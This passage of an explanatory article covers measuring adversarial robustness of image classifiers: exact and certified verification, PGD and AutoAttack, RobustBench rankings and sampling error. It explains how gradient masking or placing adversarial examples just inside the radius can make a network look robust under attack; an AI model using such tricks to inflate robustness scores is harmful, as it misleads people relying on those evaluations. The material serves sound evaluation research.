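| Fully connected | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.74% | 5.72 points | 11.39 points | 3.69 s |
| Convolutional | 0.2 | 4.23% | 10.68% | 6.45 points | 13.27 points | 7.32 s |
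| Convolutional | 0.3 | 11.40% | 25.79% | 14.39 points | 23.63 points | 5.13 s |
| Convolutional | 0.4 | 26.13% | 48.98% | 22.85 points | 36.36 points | 5.07 s |

The first network mislabels 189 of the 10,000 images. It labels another 249 correctly but has an adversarial example within the radius, and it is robust on the remaining 9,562. The earlier verifier failed to prove robustness for 144 of those 9,562 images, so its upper bound on the gap was 3.93 points, while the true gap is 2.49. For two of the other networks, the earlier upper bound was about twice the true gap. The experimenters also ran an attack for comparison, which underestimated the gap because it missed some of the adversarial examples.

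Checking the whole test set took about ten hours on eight processors for networks like the first two, roughly as long as training them on one graphics processor. For the first network, the solver didn't need to branch on at least half of the images, because the bounds had already settled them. Those bounds had to be computed for the particular ball, since computing them for all valid images instead raised the mean time from 3.52 to 57.96 seconds.

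### Why training matters more than size

The same program ran out of time on some images for the other networks in the study. One of these had the same design and number of ReLUs (4,804) as the first network in the table above, but verifying it took an average of 135.74 seconds per image instead of 3.52. The two networks differed in their training. The first network's training minimised a provable upper bound on its worst-case loss in the ball, while the second used adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples found by an attack.

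Tjeng and colleagues counted how many ReLUs remained undecided after the bounding step and how many of the ten labels the program could rule out. The figures below are per-image averages at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1.

| Network and training | ReLUs | Undecided ReLUs | Labels ruled out | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, provable bound | 4,804 | 121 | 6.57 | 3.52 s |
| Convolutional, adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 3.14 | 135.74 s |
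| Larger convolutional, provable bound | 48,064 | 312 | 6.87 | 46.33 s |
| Fully connected, adversarial | 400 | 55 | 4.77 | 3.69 s |
| Fully connected, a different provable bound | 500 | 298 | 0.00 | 312.43 s |

The network with 500 ReLUs took longer to verify than the one with 48,064. Most of the larger network's ReLUs never change state inside the ball, so the solver can treat them as fixed. In the smaller network, the bounds leave the state of more than half of the ReLUs undecided, and they could not rule out any label. Training with a provable bound therefore does not guarantee easy verification. The solver reached a result for every image on the adversarially trained network with 400 ReLUs, so adversarial training does not always make verification hard.

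### Certified training and what it costs

Certified training aims to produce networks that are easy to verify. Ideally, training would minimise the worst loss that any perturbation in the ball can cause, but computing that loss exactly is as hard as verification. Adversarial training instead uses the loss at a perturbation found by an attack, which can underestimate the worst loss. Certified training uses a provable upper bound, which can be too high. This bound often comes from interval bound propagation, which takes little compute and gives bounds that training can tighten by adjusting the network's weights.

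The one-number example shows why this can lower standard accuracy. Interval bounds give a margin of −0.3, so certified training would penalise the network even though its true margin never falls below 0.5. Deleting both ReLUs would remove the penalty, because the margin would then be 0.5 everywhere and the interval bound would be exact, but the network would no longer respond to x. A network that has to distinguish many classes can misclassify more inputs if it loses that kind of response.

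Training with bounds tighter than interval bounds has consistently produced worse networks, according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026). The paper cites earlier work that attributes this to the tighter bounds making the training objective discontinuous and harder to optimise. The best recent methods combine interval bounds with adversarial examples. The combined loss is no longer a provable upper bound during training, so a verifier has to check the finished network.

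CTBench, a shared library and benchmark for certified training, shows how much it helps to combine interval bounds with adversarial training. For CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, a network trained with interval bounds alone reaches 67.49% standard accuracy and 55.99% certified accuracy, the share of images on which the network is proved to be both correct and robust. MTL-IBP, which combines the two, reaches 78.82% and 64.41%.

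Melis and colleagues go slightly further with a method called AD-CERT. They first train a "teacher" network on adversarial examples. They then train a "student" network of the same design to match, on adversarially altered images, the teacher's outputs on the unaltered ones. A second term in the student's loss penalises poor interval bounds. The table below gives the accuracy of the teachers and students. It also shows how many images were still classified correctly under AutoAttack, a widely used collection of attacks, and how many the student provably classified correctly throughout the ball.

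| Images and ℓ∞ radius | Teacher: standard | Student: standard | Student: correct under AutoAttack | Student: certified | Student: survived attack without a proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.47% | 99.25% | 98.55% | 98.53% | 0.02 points |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43% | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% | 0.66 points |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67% | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% | 3.31 points |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55% | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% | 0.85 points |
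| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78% | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% | 2.95 points |

TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes. For the student models, the attacks and proofs together leave at most 3.31% of the images unresolved. But at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the student's standard accuracy is almost 20 percentage points below the teacher's.

Melis and colleagues report a certified accuracy of about 0% for the teachers, because the verifier could not prove any of the first ten images in each setting robust within 1,000 seconds. Ten images is a small sample. Even if the verifier could prove a quarter of all images robust, it would fail on all ten images in a random sample about once in 18 tries. But it failed on all ten for all five teachers, and the result fits what Tjeng and colleagues found for their adversarially trained convolutional network.

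Without robustness proofs, a teacher's gap is very uncertain. The CIFAR-10 teacher for radius 8/255 is correct on 73.55% of the images and stays correct on 41.99% under AutoAttack, so its gap on those images is at least 31.56 points. The gap could be as large as 73.55 points, because none of the 41.99% has been proved robust. Certified training doesn't help measure this gap, because it produces a different network with its own gap.

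Certified accuracy depends on how easily the verifier can check a network as well as on how robust the network is. Melis and colleagues varied the weight of the interval-bound term on TinyImageNet. As they lowered it, standard accuracy and accuracy under attack rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, they also trained AD-CERT and a rival method, CC-DIST, with the same teacher and software. CC-DIST had higher accuracy under attack (69.97% against 68.38%) but lower certified accuracy (59.80% against 65.20%). The CC-DIST network may be robust on more images even though the verifier could prove robustness on fewer.

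On CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, AD-CERT improves on the best previous certified accuracy for ReLU networks by an average of only 0.37 points. At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the paper reports two results for AD-CERT that differ by 0.24 points.

### What verifiers can settle in 2026

The strongest current verifiers combine linear bounds with branch and bound and run both on graphics processors, which can bound many pieces of the ball at once. α,β-CROWN also adds the conditions from each split to its linear bounds, which tightens them as the search goes on. For smaller networks, it can use the mixed-integer encoding as well.

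Ladner and colleagues report for what share of a whole test set α,β-CROWN can determine whether a network is robust. The results cover six certifiably trained networks, with 10,000 test images each. All six networks belong to the seven-layer convolutional family that is usual in this research, and three have wider layers. The verifier had a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

| Images and ℓ∞ radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unresolved |
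|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Overall, the verifier left 2,994 of the 60,000 images unresolved, or about 5%. For the wide CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, it used more than 16 days of computing time on the 1,433 images that reached the time limit without a verdict.

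Unresolved images also make the two CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 hard to compare. The wide network's certified accuracy is almost six points lower, but its share of unresolved images is almost eight points higher. If every unresolved image were robust, the wide network would have a robust accuracy of 74.61% and the normal one 72.62%. So we can't tell from the certified accuracies alone which network is more robust.

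The competition's own results look better. In its main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions, about 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. But these questions are not a random sample of test images. They also cover tasks such as aircraft collision avoidance and power grids, and the people who propose them often remove the easy ones. The totals also don't show how fast the field is improving, because the questions change each year. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes 16 benchmarks in the main track, and the 2026 main track had 24.

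One competition benchmark does show the value of branching. It consists of 60 images for the six networks above, chosen to include many difficult ones. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, runs an attack and then computes linear bounds without splitting. It and α,β-CROWN each found 11 counterexamples, but α,β-CROWN also proved 27 images robust, while SuperSimple proved none.

The largest network in the competition is VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters. Its benchmark has only 18 questions, some of which let the adversary change just one pixel, so the network's size overstates the progress in verification. Other benchmarks use smaller networks but let the adversary change the whole image. Two of these networks, which sort CIFAR-100 images into 100 classes, have 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters and up to 19 convolutional layers. α,β-CROWN settled 160 of 200 questions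 about them, with a limit of 100 seconds per question. It would probably settle a larger share of an ordinary test set, because the benchmark's proposers had already removed the images that a basic linear bound could prove robust.

Transformers are harder to verify because they contain more complicated functions than ReLUs. The two CIFAR-10 transformers in the competition have only two or three layers and a standard accuracy of about 60%. The ℓ∞ radius is 1/255, an eighth of the radius at which researchers usually compare CIFAR-10 classifiers under attack.

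### Can a proof of robustness be wrong?

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on a test set's robust accuracy only if the verifier is sound, meaning that it never certifies a ball that contains an adversarial example. A false proof raises certified accuracy and can make the gap look smaller than it is.

Rounding can cause false proofs even if the method is mathematically correct. Many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, but computers store numbers with limited precision. If the margin is very close to zero, rounding can change its sign, and two programs that add the same numbers in different orders can return different labels. It may then be unclear whether an adversarial example exists.

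Earlier editions of the competition allowed for rounding by accepting counterexamples that slightly violated the conditions of the question, so one tool could correctly prove a network robust while another received credit for a counterexample just outside the ball. Since 2026, a counterexample has to lie within the ball, with no tolerance, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of standard software. If the output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still receives its points, but the organisers don't use the result against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict in these borderline cases still depends on the software that runs the network.

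Verifiers can also contain programming errors, which are hard to notice. If a tool wrongly declares a network robust, the organisers can prove the error only if another tool finds a counterexample. Two benchmarks therefore include problems designed to expose false proofs. SoundnessBench contains adversarial examples that its designers made hard for standard attacks to find. SAT ReLU turns 100 logical formulas into networks, much as the proof of NP-completeness does. The designers know that 50 of the formulas have a solution, so a verifier is wrong if it reports that no counterexample exists for one of those 50.

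In the 2026 main track, the organisers counted 955 faulty results for a tool called Agate, 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN. The count includes false proofs as well as cases where a tool claimed to have a counterexample but didn't supply a valid one. Agate's developer attributes part of its total to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. Vibecheck, which came second overall, had no faulty results in this count, although its developers had an AI programming assistant write it in two months.

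For α,β-CROWN, one faulty result among more than 3,000 is a much smaller problem than leaving up to 14% of a test set unresolved. But the count includes only errors that someone caught, and users mostly have to trust the verifier's code when it reports that no adversarial example exists. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof of robustness that a separate program can check.

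## How far can a score based on attacks be trusted?

Verifiers can prove almost nothing about the adversarially trained networks with the highest robustness scores, so researchers measure those networks with attacks. A network's empirical robust accuracy is the share of all test images that it labels correctly and for which the attacks find no adversarial example.

An attack can fail even when an adversarial example exists within ε, so a score based on attacks can overestimate robust accuracy but can't underestimate it. Standard accuracy minus the score is therefore only a lower bound on the gap. Adding another attack can only lower the score or leave it unchanged.

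### How projected gradient descent works

Most attacks on image classifiers are versions of projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD looks for the point in the ball where the network's loss is highest. In the ℓ∞ norm, it works as follows:

1. Pick a random starting point in the ball around the test image x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at that point. For each pixel value, its sign shows whether raising or lowering the value would increase the loss.
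3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step s in the direction that increases the loss.
4. If a value is now more than ε from its original, move it back to a distance of exactly ε. If it is outside the valid range from 0 to 1, move it to the nearer end. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, and check whether the network now returns a wrong label.

In symbols, one round is

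x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + s · sign(∇L(x_t)) )

where L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient, sign turns each entry into +1, −1 or 0, and Π is the projection. Despite its name, the attack climbs the loss, which is the same as descending on the negative of the loss.

PGD always finds the worst perturbation for the summing classifier because the gradient points the same way everywhere in the ball. With a radius of 0.1 and a step size of 0.025, every coordinate reaches its lower limit within eight rounds.

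### Why the search can fail

In a deep network, the result may depend on where the search starts. For example, the earlier one-number classifier has the score 1 − 20 × ReLU(z − 0.9) and a ball from −1 to 1. Its label is wrong whenever z is above 0.95, but a search that starts below 0.9 never moves because the score is flat there.

Only 5% of the starting points lie above 0.9, so a single run of PGD finds an adversarial example 5% of the time. Ten runs from fresh random points find one about 40% of the time, and 50 runs about 92%. But restarts help much less when many inputs have to change together. If the score stayed flat until ten separate inputs had all passed 0.9, only about one starting point in ten trillion would have a useful gradient.

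PGD is also more likely to miss an adversarial example when even the nearest one is close to the edge of the ball. Here the nearest one is at a distance of 0.95, just inside a ball of radius 1. If the radius were 2, the ball would run from −2 to 2 and 27.5% of the starting points would lie above 0.9.

Tjeng and colleagues found this pattern in trained networks. They grouped the vulnerable test images for four of their convolutional digit classifiers by the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example, then ran PGD from one random starting point per image. PGD nearly always succeeded when the distance was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the distance approached ε. They point out that a developer could exploit this by training a network so that most of its adversarial examples lie just inside ε, which would make the network look robust under PGD even though it isn't.

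### PGD against exact answers

The solver that Tjeng and colleagues used to measure exact gaps also shows how many adversarial examples PGD missed. In the table, an image is vulnerable if the network labels it correctly but its ball contains an adversarial example.

| Network | ℓ∞ radius | Gap according to PGD | Exact gap | Vulnerable images that PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.1 | 2.22 points | 2.49 points | 27 of 249 (11%) |
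| Fully connected | 0.1 | 5.01 points | 5.72 points | 71 of 572 (12%) |
| Convolutional | 0.2 | 5.31 points | 6.45 points | 114 of 645 (18%) |
| Convolutional | 0.3 | 11.30 points | 14.39 points | 309 of 1,439 (21%) |
| Convolutional | 0.4 | 13.09 points | 22.85 points | 976 of 2,285 (43%) |

At a radius of 0.1, PGD underestimates the gap for the convolutional network by about a quarter of a point. At 0.4, it underestimates the gap by almost ten points. Someone with only the PGD results would conclude that the gap grows by less than two points between radii of 0.3 and 0.4, when it grows by more than eight.

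PGD also missed adversarial examples on networks that the solver could not finish checking. For the network with 500 ReLUs, PGD put the gap at 7.33 points, but the solver found enough adversarial examples to show that the gap was at least 10.18. For two small CIFAR-10 networks, PGD's estimates were 9.09 and 3.59 points, but the true gaps were at least 10.70 and 4.36.

These figures don't give a general error rate for attacks. The convolutional networks in the table were trained with a provable bound, and PGD may behave differently on networks trained against PGD. The only adversarially trained network in the table is the fully connected one, and PGD missed about the same share of its vulnerable images as it did for the convolutional network at the same radius. Researchers have also built stronger attacks since 2017.

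### A small error in distance can change the verdict

Marro and Lombardi tested a pool of attacks instead of PGD alone and measured distance instead of success at a fixed radius. They trained nine small networks on MNIST and nine on CIFAR-10, using three designs and three training methods for each dataset. For each of about 2,300 test images per dataset, they ran seven attacks and kept the closest adversarial example. They then used the solver from Tjeng and colleagues to calculate the exact distance to the decision boundary.

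The pool overestimated the distance by an average of 4.09% on MNIST and 2.21% on CIFAR-10 when the attacks were set to search thoroughly. With faster settings, the averages were 4.65% and 2.04%, so the extra computing time made little difference. One of the seven attacks only added random noise to the image, and another, the fast gradient method, took a single gradient step. Removing both had a negligible effect on how well the pool's distances predicted the exact ones.

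Even an average error of 4% can change whether an image counts as robust. Suppose the nearest adversarial example is at a distance of 0.098 and ε is 0.1. An attack that overestimates the distance by 4.09% finds its closest adversarial example at about 0.102, outside the ball, so the image wrongly counts as robust. If the attack made the same relative error on every image, it would do this for every image with a true distance between about 0.096 and 0.1.

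The number of wrong verdicts depends on how many images have distances in that band. If the distances for a test set were spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, the band would contain about 2% of the images, so the measured gap would be about two percentage points too low. The error would be larger if training had left many images with adversarial examples just inside the radius. The average error also doesn't show how large the errors on individual images can be. On MNIST, the pool's estimate was off by 1/255 or more for about one image in five.

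Marro and Lombardi found a nearly linear relationship between attack distances and exact distances, and suggest using a fitted line to correct the estimates. This could give a better estimate of the gap, but it would no longer be a guaranteed lower bound, because a corrected distance below ε doesn't supply an adversarial example. The line also has to be fitted to exact distances, which are available only for networks small enough to verify.

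It is unclear whether these results apply to large networks. The 18 networks have between about 2,000 and 80,000 parameters, while WideResNet-28-10, a common design among robust classifiers, has about 36 million. The small CIFAR-10 networks are correct on only 32% to 56% of unaltered images. The comparison also leaves out about 12% of the MNIST results and 16% of the CIFAR-10 results, because the solver could not determine the exact distance. The attacks may also have done worse on those images.

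### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Attacks have settings, such as the step size and the number of rounds, and a poor choice can make a weak network look robust. AutoAttack, the collection of attacks behind the scores on RobustBench, removes most of these choices. It runs four attacks in turn and passes on only the images that have survived so far:

- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that reduces its own step size when progress stalls. It uses the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for training classifiers.
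- APGD-DLR searches in the same way but uses a loss based on differences between the network's scores. The full version aims at several wrong labels in turn.
- FAB looks for the nearest point with a different label instead of the point with the highest loss.
- Square Attack doesn't use gradients. It makes random changes to square patches of the image and keeps the changes that bring the network closer to a mistake.

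A small demonstration by Croce and colleagues shows why several attacks are better than one. It tests the network from Carmon and colleagues on 50 CIFAR-10 images, 46 of which the network labels correctly. Simple PGD fails to break 29 of these, which gives a score of 58%. APGD-CE breaks 19 of the 46 and leaves 27. APGD-DLR then breaks one more, which gives a score of 52%. Fifty images are far too few to measure the network's robust accuracy, but the results show that at least three of the images that survived simple PGD were not robust.

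According to Croce and colleagues, AutoAttack lowered almost all of the robust accuracies reported in the original publications. For example, *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, by Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and J. Zico Kolter, reported a robust accuracy of 58% for one network, but AutoAttack reduced it to 53.42%. The network's standard accuracy is 85.34%, so the estimated gap rose from about 27 points to about 32.

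RobustBench also restricts which networks it accepts. Its rules, set out by Croce and colleagues, require a network to have gradients that are generally not zero, to give the same output for the same input every time, and to classify without solving an optimisation problem. Zero gradients give PGD no direction to follow, randomness makes the gradients noisy, and an optimisation loop can make them hard to compute. Croce and colleagues argue that, unless they come with a proof, defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust.

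Anyone can submit a better attack on a listed network. RobustBench then shows the lower figure next to the AutoAttack score and uses it to rank the network. The table gives the leaders by best known robust accuracy. The first row shows the ranking on the RobustBench website on 2 April 2026. The other rows come from the tables that Croce and colleagues publish with the RobustBench software, as of 22 May 2026, and may lag behind the website.

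| Images | Norm and radius | Leading network | Standard accuracy | Empirical robust accuracy | Gap on the test images is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 19.97 points |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.54% | 84.97% | 10.57 points |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 32.56 points |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | MIMIR Swin-L | 78.62% | 59.68% | 18.94 points |

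### Gradient masking

Gradient masking happens when a network's gradients stop being useful for finding adversarial examples, even though the examples still exist. The accuracy measured under attack then rises while the true robust accuracy stays the same.

The simplest way to mask gradients is to multiply all of a network's scores by a large number. Suppose a classifier has two labels and its margin at an input is m. The cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), and its slope with respect to m has size 1/(1 + e^m). At a margin of 5, that size is about 0.007, which is enough for PGD because PGD uses only the gradient's sign. If the developer multiplies both scores by 100, the margin becomes 500 and the size of the slope falls to about 10^−217. 32-bit arithmetic rounds anything below about 10^−45 to zero, so PGD computes a gradient of exactly zero and stays where it started.

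Multiplying the scores by 100 doesn't change which one is highest, so the network returns the same label for every image. It has the same adversarial examples, but PGD can no longer find them. AutoAttack's DLR loss guards against this trick by dividing one difference between scores by another, which cancels the factor of 100.

Other kinds of masking are harder to undo. If a network rounds its inputs, its output is flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps that don't show up in the gradient. If a network adds random noise, its gradient is different on each run. Developers often add such features hoping to block adversarial examples, and then take the failure of a gradient attack as confirmation that the features work.

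An experimenter can look for signs of gradient masking. An attack that uses gradients has more information than one that uses only the network's outputs, so it should usually do better. If random search finds more adversarial examples than a gradient attack does, the gradients are probably misleading. They are probably also misleading if adversarial examples made for a different network fool the network under test more often than examples made for it directly.

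Both signs appear in RobustBench's listed results. One defence, k-winners-take-all, replaces ReLUs with a rule that keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Which values are kept can change abruptly as the image changes, so the gradient at one point is a poor guide to nearby points. AutoAttack gave a robust accuracy of 18.50% for a network with this defence. One run of APGD-CE and 30 runs of Square Attack lowered that estimate to 7.40%. For a different, adversarially trained network with the same defence, another evaluation gave a robust accuracy of only 0.16%.

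### Defences that failed under better attacks

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence. MagNet, for example, protected a classifier by using a model of what genuine images look like. Marro and Lombardi recount how Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke it in 2017 by searching for images that the classifier would mislabel but MagNet would accept as genuine. An attack that aimed only for a wrong label would have made MagNet look stronger than it was.

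Many other defences have failed in a similar way. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke several published defences in *Obfuscated gradients give a false sense of security*. "Obfuscated gradients" is their term for gradient masking. Tjeng and colleagues cite the paper as a reason not to rely on attacks alone. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke more defences, some of which their own developers had already tested with adaptive attacks. Marro and Lombardi also list failures from 2016, 2017, 2019 and 2022.

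Standardised evaluation still overestimates the robustness of some networks. Three networks on RobustBench were made by adding a component to an adversarially trained network. Each scored higher than the original network under AutoAttack, but a better attack then lowered its score below the original network's.

| Added component | Original network | With the component, AutoAttack | With the component, better attack |
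|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE block (2021) | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse (2024), on RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse (2024), on WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |

The neural ODE block computes its output by solving a differential equation. The better attack on it reused adversarial examples made for the original network, and these fooled the new network on many images where AutoAttack had failed. MeanSparse removes small variations in the network's internal values. The better attack on it was APGD with BPDA, which runs the real network forwards but computes the gradient with a smoother replacement for the component that makes the gradient hard to use.

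The larger MeanSparse network has the highest AutoAttack score on RobustBench for CIFAR-10, 75.28%, but it ranks second because RobustBench orders networks by their best known robust accuracy, which is 73.10% for this one. RobustBench also marks networks whose AutoAttack score may be unreliable. It marks the neural ODE and k-winners-take-all networks but neither MeanSparse network, so the absence of a warning is not good evidence that a score is accurate.

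The errors in the table are at most about seven points, much smaller than a defence's fall from a high score to almost zero. They still matter, because each one is larger than the improvement the component seemed to bring. But the lower scores don't prove that the components made the networks less robust, because the original networks' scores also come from attacks and may also be too high.

Marro and Lombardi offer a theoretical reason why so many defences have failed. An attacker has to find one adversarial example in the ball, while a developer has to choose the network's weights so that none exists. Marro and Lombardi prove that choosing such weights for a ReLU network is complete for the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ, even if the network has to be robust at only one input. This class contains NP, and theorists conjecture that its hardest problems are strictly harder than those in NP. The theorem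 concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that any particular defence had to fail. Weak testing is a simpler explanation for many of the failures, since better attacks found adversarial examples that the original tests had missed.

### Does a stable score mean an accurate one?

The components in the table above are unusual. Most networks on RobustBench are ordinary convolutional networks or transformers, trained adversarially, with nothing added to interfere with the gradients. For these networks, there is a reasonable case that AutoAttack's scores are close to the true robust accuracy.

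Part of the case for trusting AutoAttack's scores is that adding another strong attack barely lowered them. For 11 adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, the developers combined AutoAttack with an attack called MultiTargeted, and RobustBench lists both results. The extra attack lowered the scores by 0.01 to 0.13 percentage points, or at most 13 of the 10,000 test images. Simple PGD had missed far more than that on the digit networks.

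A score based on attacks can be checked more directly when a network's robustness has been proved for some images. RobustBench lists one certifiably trained CIFAR-10 network with a standard accuracy of 44.73%, a score of 32.64% under AutoAttack and a certified accuracy of 32.24%, which is the share of images it provably classifies correctly under any allowed perturbation. Its gap on the test set is therefore between 12.09 and 12.49 points, and AutoAttack missed at most 40 vulnerable images. This is good evidence about that network, but it may not apply to others, because training for certification may also make vulnerable images easier for attacks to find.

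The scores have also barely changed over time. In late 2020, an earlier version of RobustBench ranked 46 networks on CIFAR-10 at the ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. At least 43 of them had exactly the same score in April 2026. If AutoAttack were missing many adversarial examples on these networks, we might expect someone to have found them after more than five years.

But this stability is weaker evidence than it looks, because a score that matches to the hundredth of a percentage point was probably copied from the earlier measurement. Rerunning AutoAttack with different random choices could easily change the result for an image or two. So we can't tell from the unchanged scores how many people attacked these networks again, or how hard they tried. Researchers who want to publish have more reason to attack a new defence than a network from 2019 that nobody claims is the best.

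*Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (2025) reports an attack with a higher success rate than AutoAttack on 95 of 105 robust models. On average, the attack needs 1/38 as many forward passes and 1/16 as many gradient computations. The count of 95 doesn't measure how far the scores would fall, because breaking one extra image is enough to beat AutoAttack on a model. It does show that AutoAttack doesn't find the lowest possible score for most of these models, and that a score can stay the same on a public ranking after researchers have found a stronger attack.

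Agreement between attacks has a similar weakness. MultiTargeted and three of AutoAttack's four parts all follow gradients, so they may all miss the same adversarial examples. The fourth part, Square Attack, uses random search, which is a weak substitute in a space with thousands of dimensions. Once a benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, developers who try many designs and publish the best-scoring one will also tend to select designs on which those attacks happen to fail. Croce and colleagues ask for outside evaluations partly to guard against this.

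In 2020, RobustBench argued that researchers could estimate robustness accurately without adaptive attacks if they restricted the kinds of networks they tested. In the later version published with the software, Croce and colleagues claim only that this is "mostly" possible. That seems right for ordinary adversarially trained networks if an error of a few tenths of a percentage point doesn't matter, but nobody has exact robust accuracies for large networks to check it against.

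However, a few tenths of a point can decide the ranking. In the ImageNet table from Croce and colleagues, the top network has a robust accuracy of 59.68% and the next one 59.56%. If both were scored on 5,000 images, as in the ImageNet evaluation command that Croce and colleagues give, the difference is six images. Adding the MultiTargeted attack lowered one CIFAR-10 network's score by 0.13 points, and an extra attack that lowered only the ImageNet leader's score by that much would reverse the order.

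## If every test point were settled, why would the result still be an estimate?

Suppose a program could always decide correctly whether an ε-ball contains an adversarial example. Running it on all 10,000 test images would give the exact gap on the test set but only an estimate of the population gap, which also depends on the other images the classifier will receive.

A proof about one ball covers only the images in that ball. At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the balls around 10,000 CIFAR-10 images contain at most one in 10^3614 of all possible images of that size. Most possible images are noise that nobody will submit, but new photographs will rarely fall in a tested ball either, because two different photographs nearly always differ by more than 8/255 in at least one of their 3,072 colour values.

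A classifier could therefore be robust in every tested ball and vulnerable everywhere else. A developer who had the test set could build such a classifier by storing the 10,000 images with their labels and returning the stored label for any input within ε of one of them, assuming no two balls with different labels overlap. The classifier could behave arbitrarily on all other inputs.

Random sampling lets us draw conclusions about untested images from the tested ones. Suppose the experimenter draws the test images independently from the data distribution, and nobody used them to build the classifier. Then the probability that any given test image is "correct but vulnerable" equals the population gap. The share of such images in the test set estimates that gap, and a larger test set makes the estimate more precise.

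### How large is the sampling error?

Let p be a population value, such as standard accuracy, robust accuracy or the gap, and let p̂ be the corresponding share of n test points. The count behind p̂ follows a binomial distribution, so p̂ has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a large test set, this gives an approximate 95% confidence interval:

p̂ ± 1.96 √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n )

If many experimenters each drew their own test set and calculated this interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain p. At an accuracy of 70%, the interval is ±2.8 percentage points with 1,000 test points and ±0.9 points with 10,000.

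Hoeffding's inequality gives a wider interval, but it holds for every n and every p without any approximation:

P[ |p̂ − p| ≥ t ] ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives t = √(ln 40 / 2n), which is 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 test points and 1.4 for 10,000. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) uses this inequality to turn the share of examples with individual certificates into a guarantee for the whole distribution. Its certificates cover random perturbations, but the same step works for worst-case perturbations.

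Neither formula contains the number of pixels, the size of the network or the radius of the ball.

### The exact MNIST gap as an estimate

For one of the MNIST networks that Tjeng and colleagues verified completely, 249 of the 10,000 test images were correctly labelled but vulnerable at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. The test-set gap is therefore exactly 2.49 points. The estimate of the population gap is 2.49 ± 0.31 points, based on a standard deviation of √(0.0249 × 0.9751 / 10,000), or 0.156 points. Hoeffding's interval of ±1.4 points is more than four times as wide because it allows for the largest possible variance, which occurs when half of all images are vulnerable, and far fewer are here.

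The calculation treats the 10,000 digits as independent draws. If many of them came from the same writer, they would carry less information and the interval should be wider.

Measuring both accuracies on the same images makes the estimate of the gap more precise. This network's standard accuracy is 98.11 ± 0.27% and its robust accuracy is 95.62 ± 0.40%. Subtracting opposite ends of these two intervals gives a gap of 2.49 ± 0.67 points. Measuring the two accuracies on separate test sets of 10,000 images would reduce the uncertainty to about ±0.48. Counting the vulnerable images in a single test set gives ±0.31, because an image that the network mislabels even without a perturbation lowers both accuracies equally and so doesn't affect the gap.

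The same reasoning applies when comparing two networks on one test set. The top two networks in the ImageNet ranking were about six images apart, assuming 5,000 test images. Only images on which one network succeeds and the other fails affect the difference between their scores. If there were even 100 such images, chance would typically move the difference by about ten images, so a lead of six is very weak evidence that one network is more robust.

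A test with no failures also leaves some uncertainty. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent points is (1 − p)^n, which falls below 5% only once p is above about 3/n. With 10,000 test points and no failures, the failure rate could therefore still be about 0.03%, or 300 failures a day for a classifier that processes a million images a day. The binomial formula above shouldn't be used here, because it would give an interval of ±0. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million, an experimenter would need about three million test points without a failure.

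### Measuring a robust classifier and learning one

For a fixed classifier, measuring robust accuracy doesn't require a larger test set than measuring standard accuracy. Robust accuracy depends on infinitely many inputs around each test point, but each point still gives one yes or no. Checking the whole ball of inputs around a point does take more computing time than checking a single prediction.

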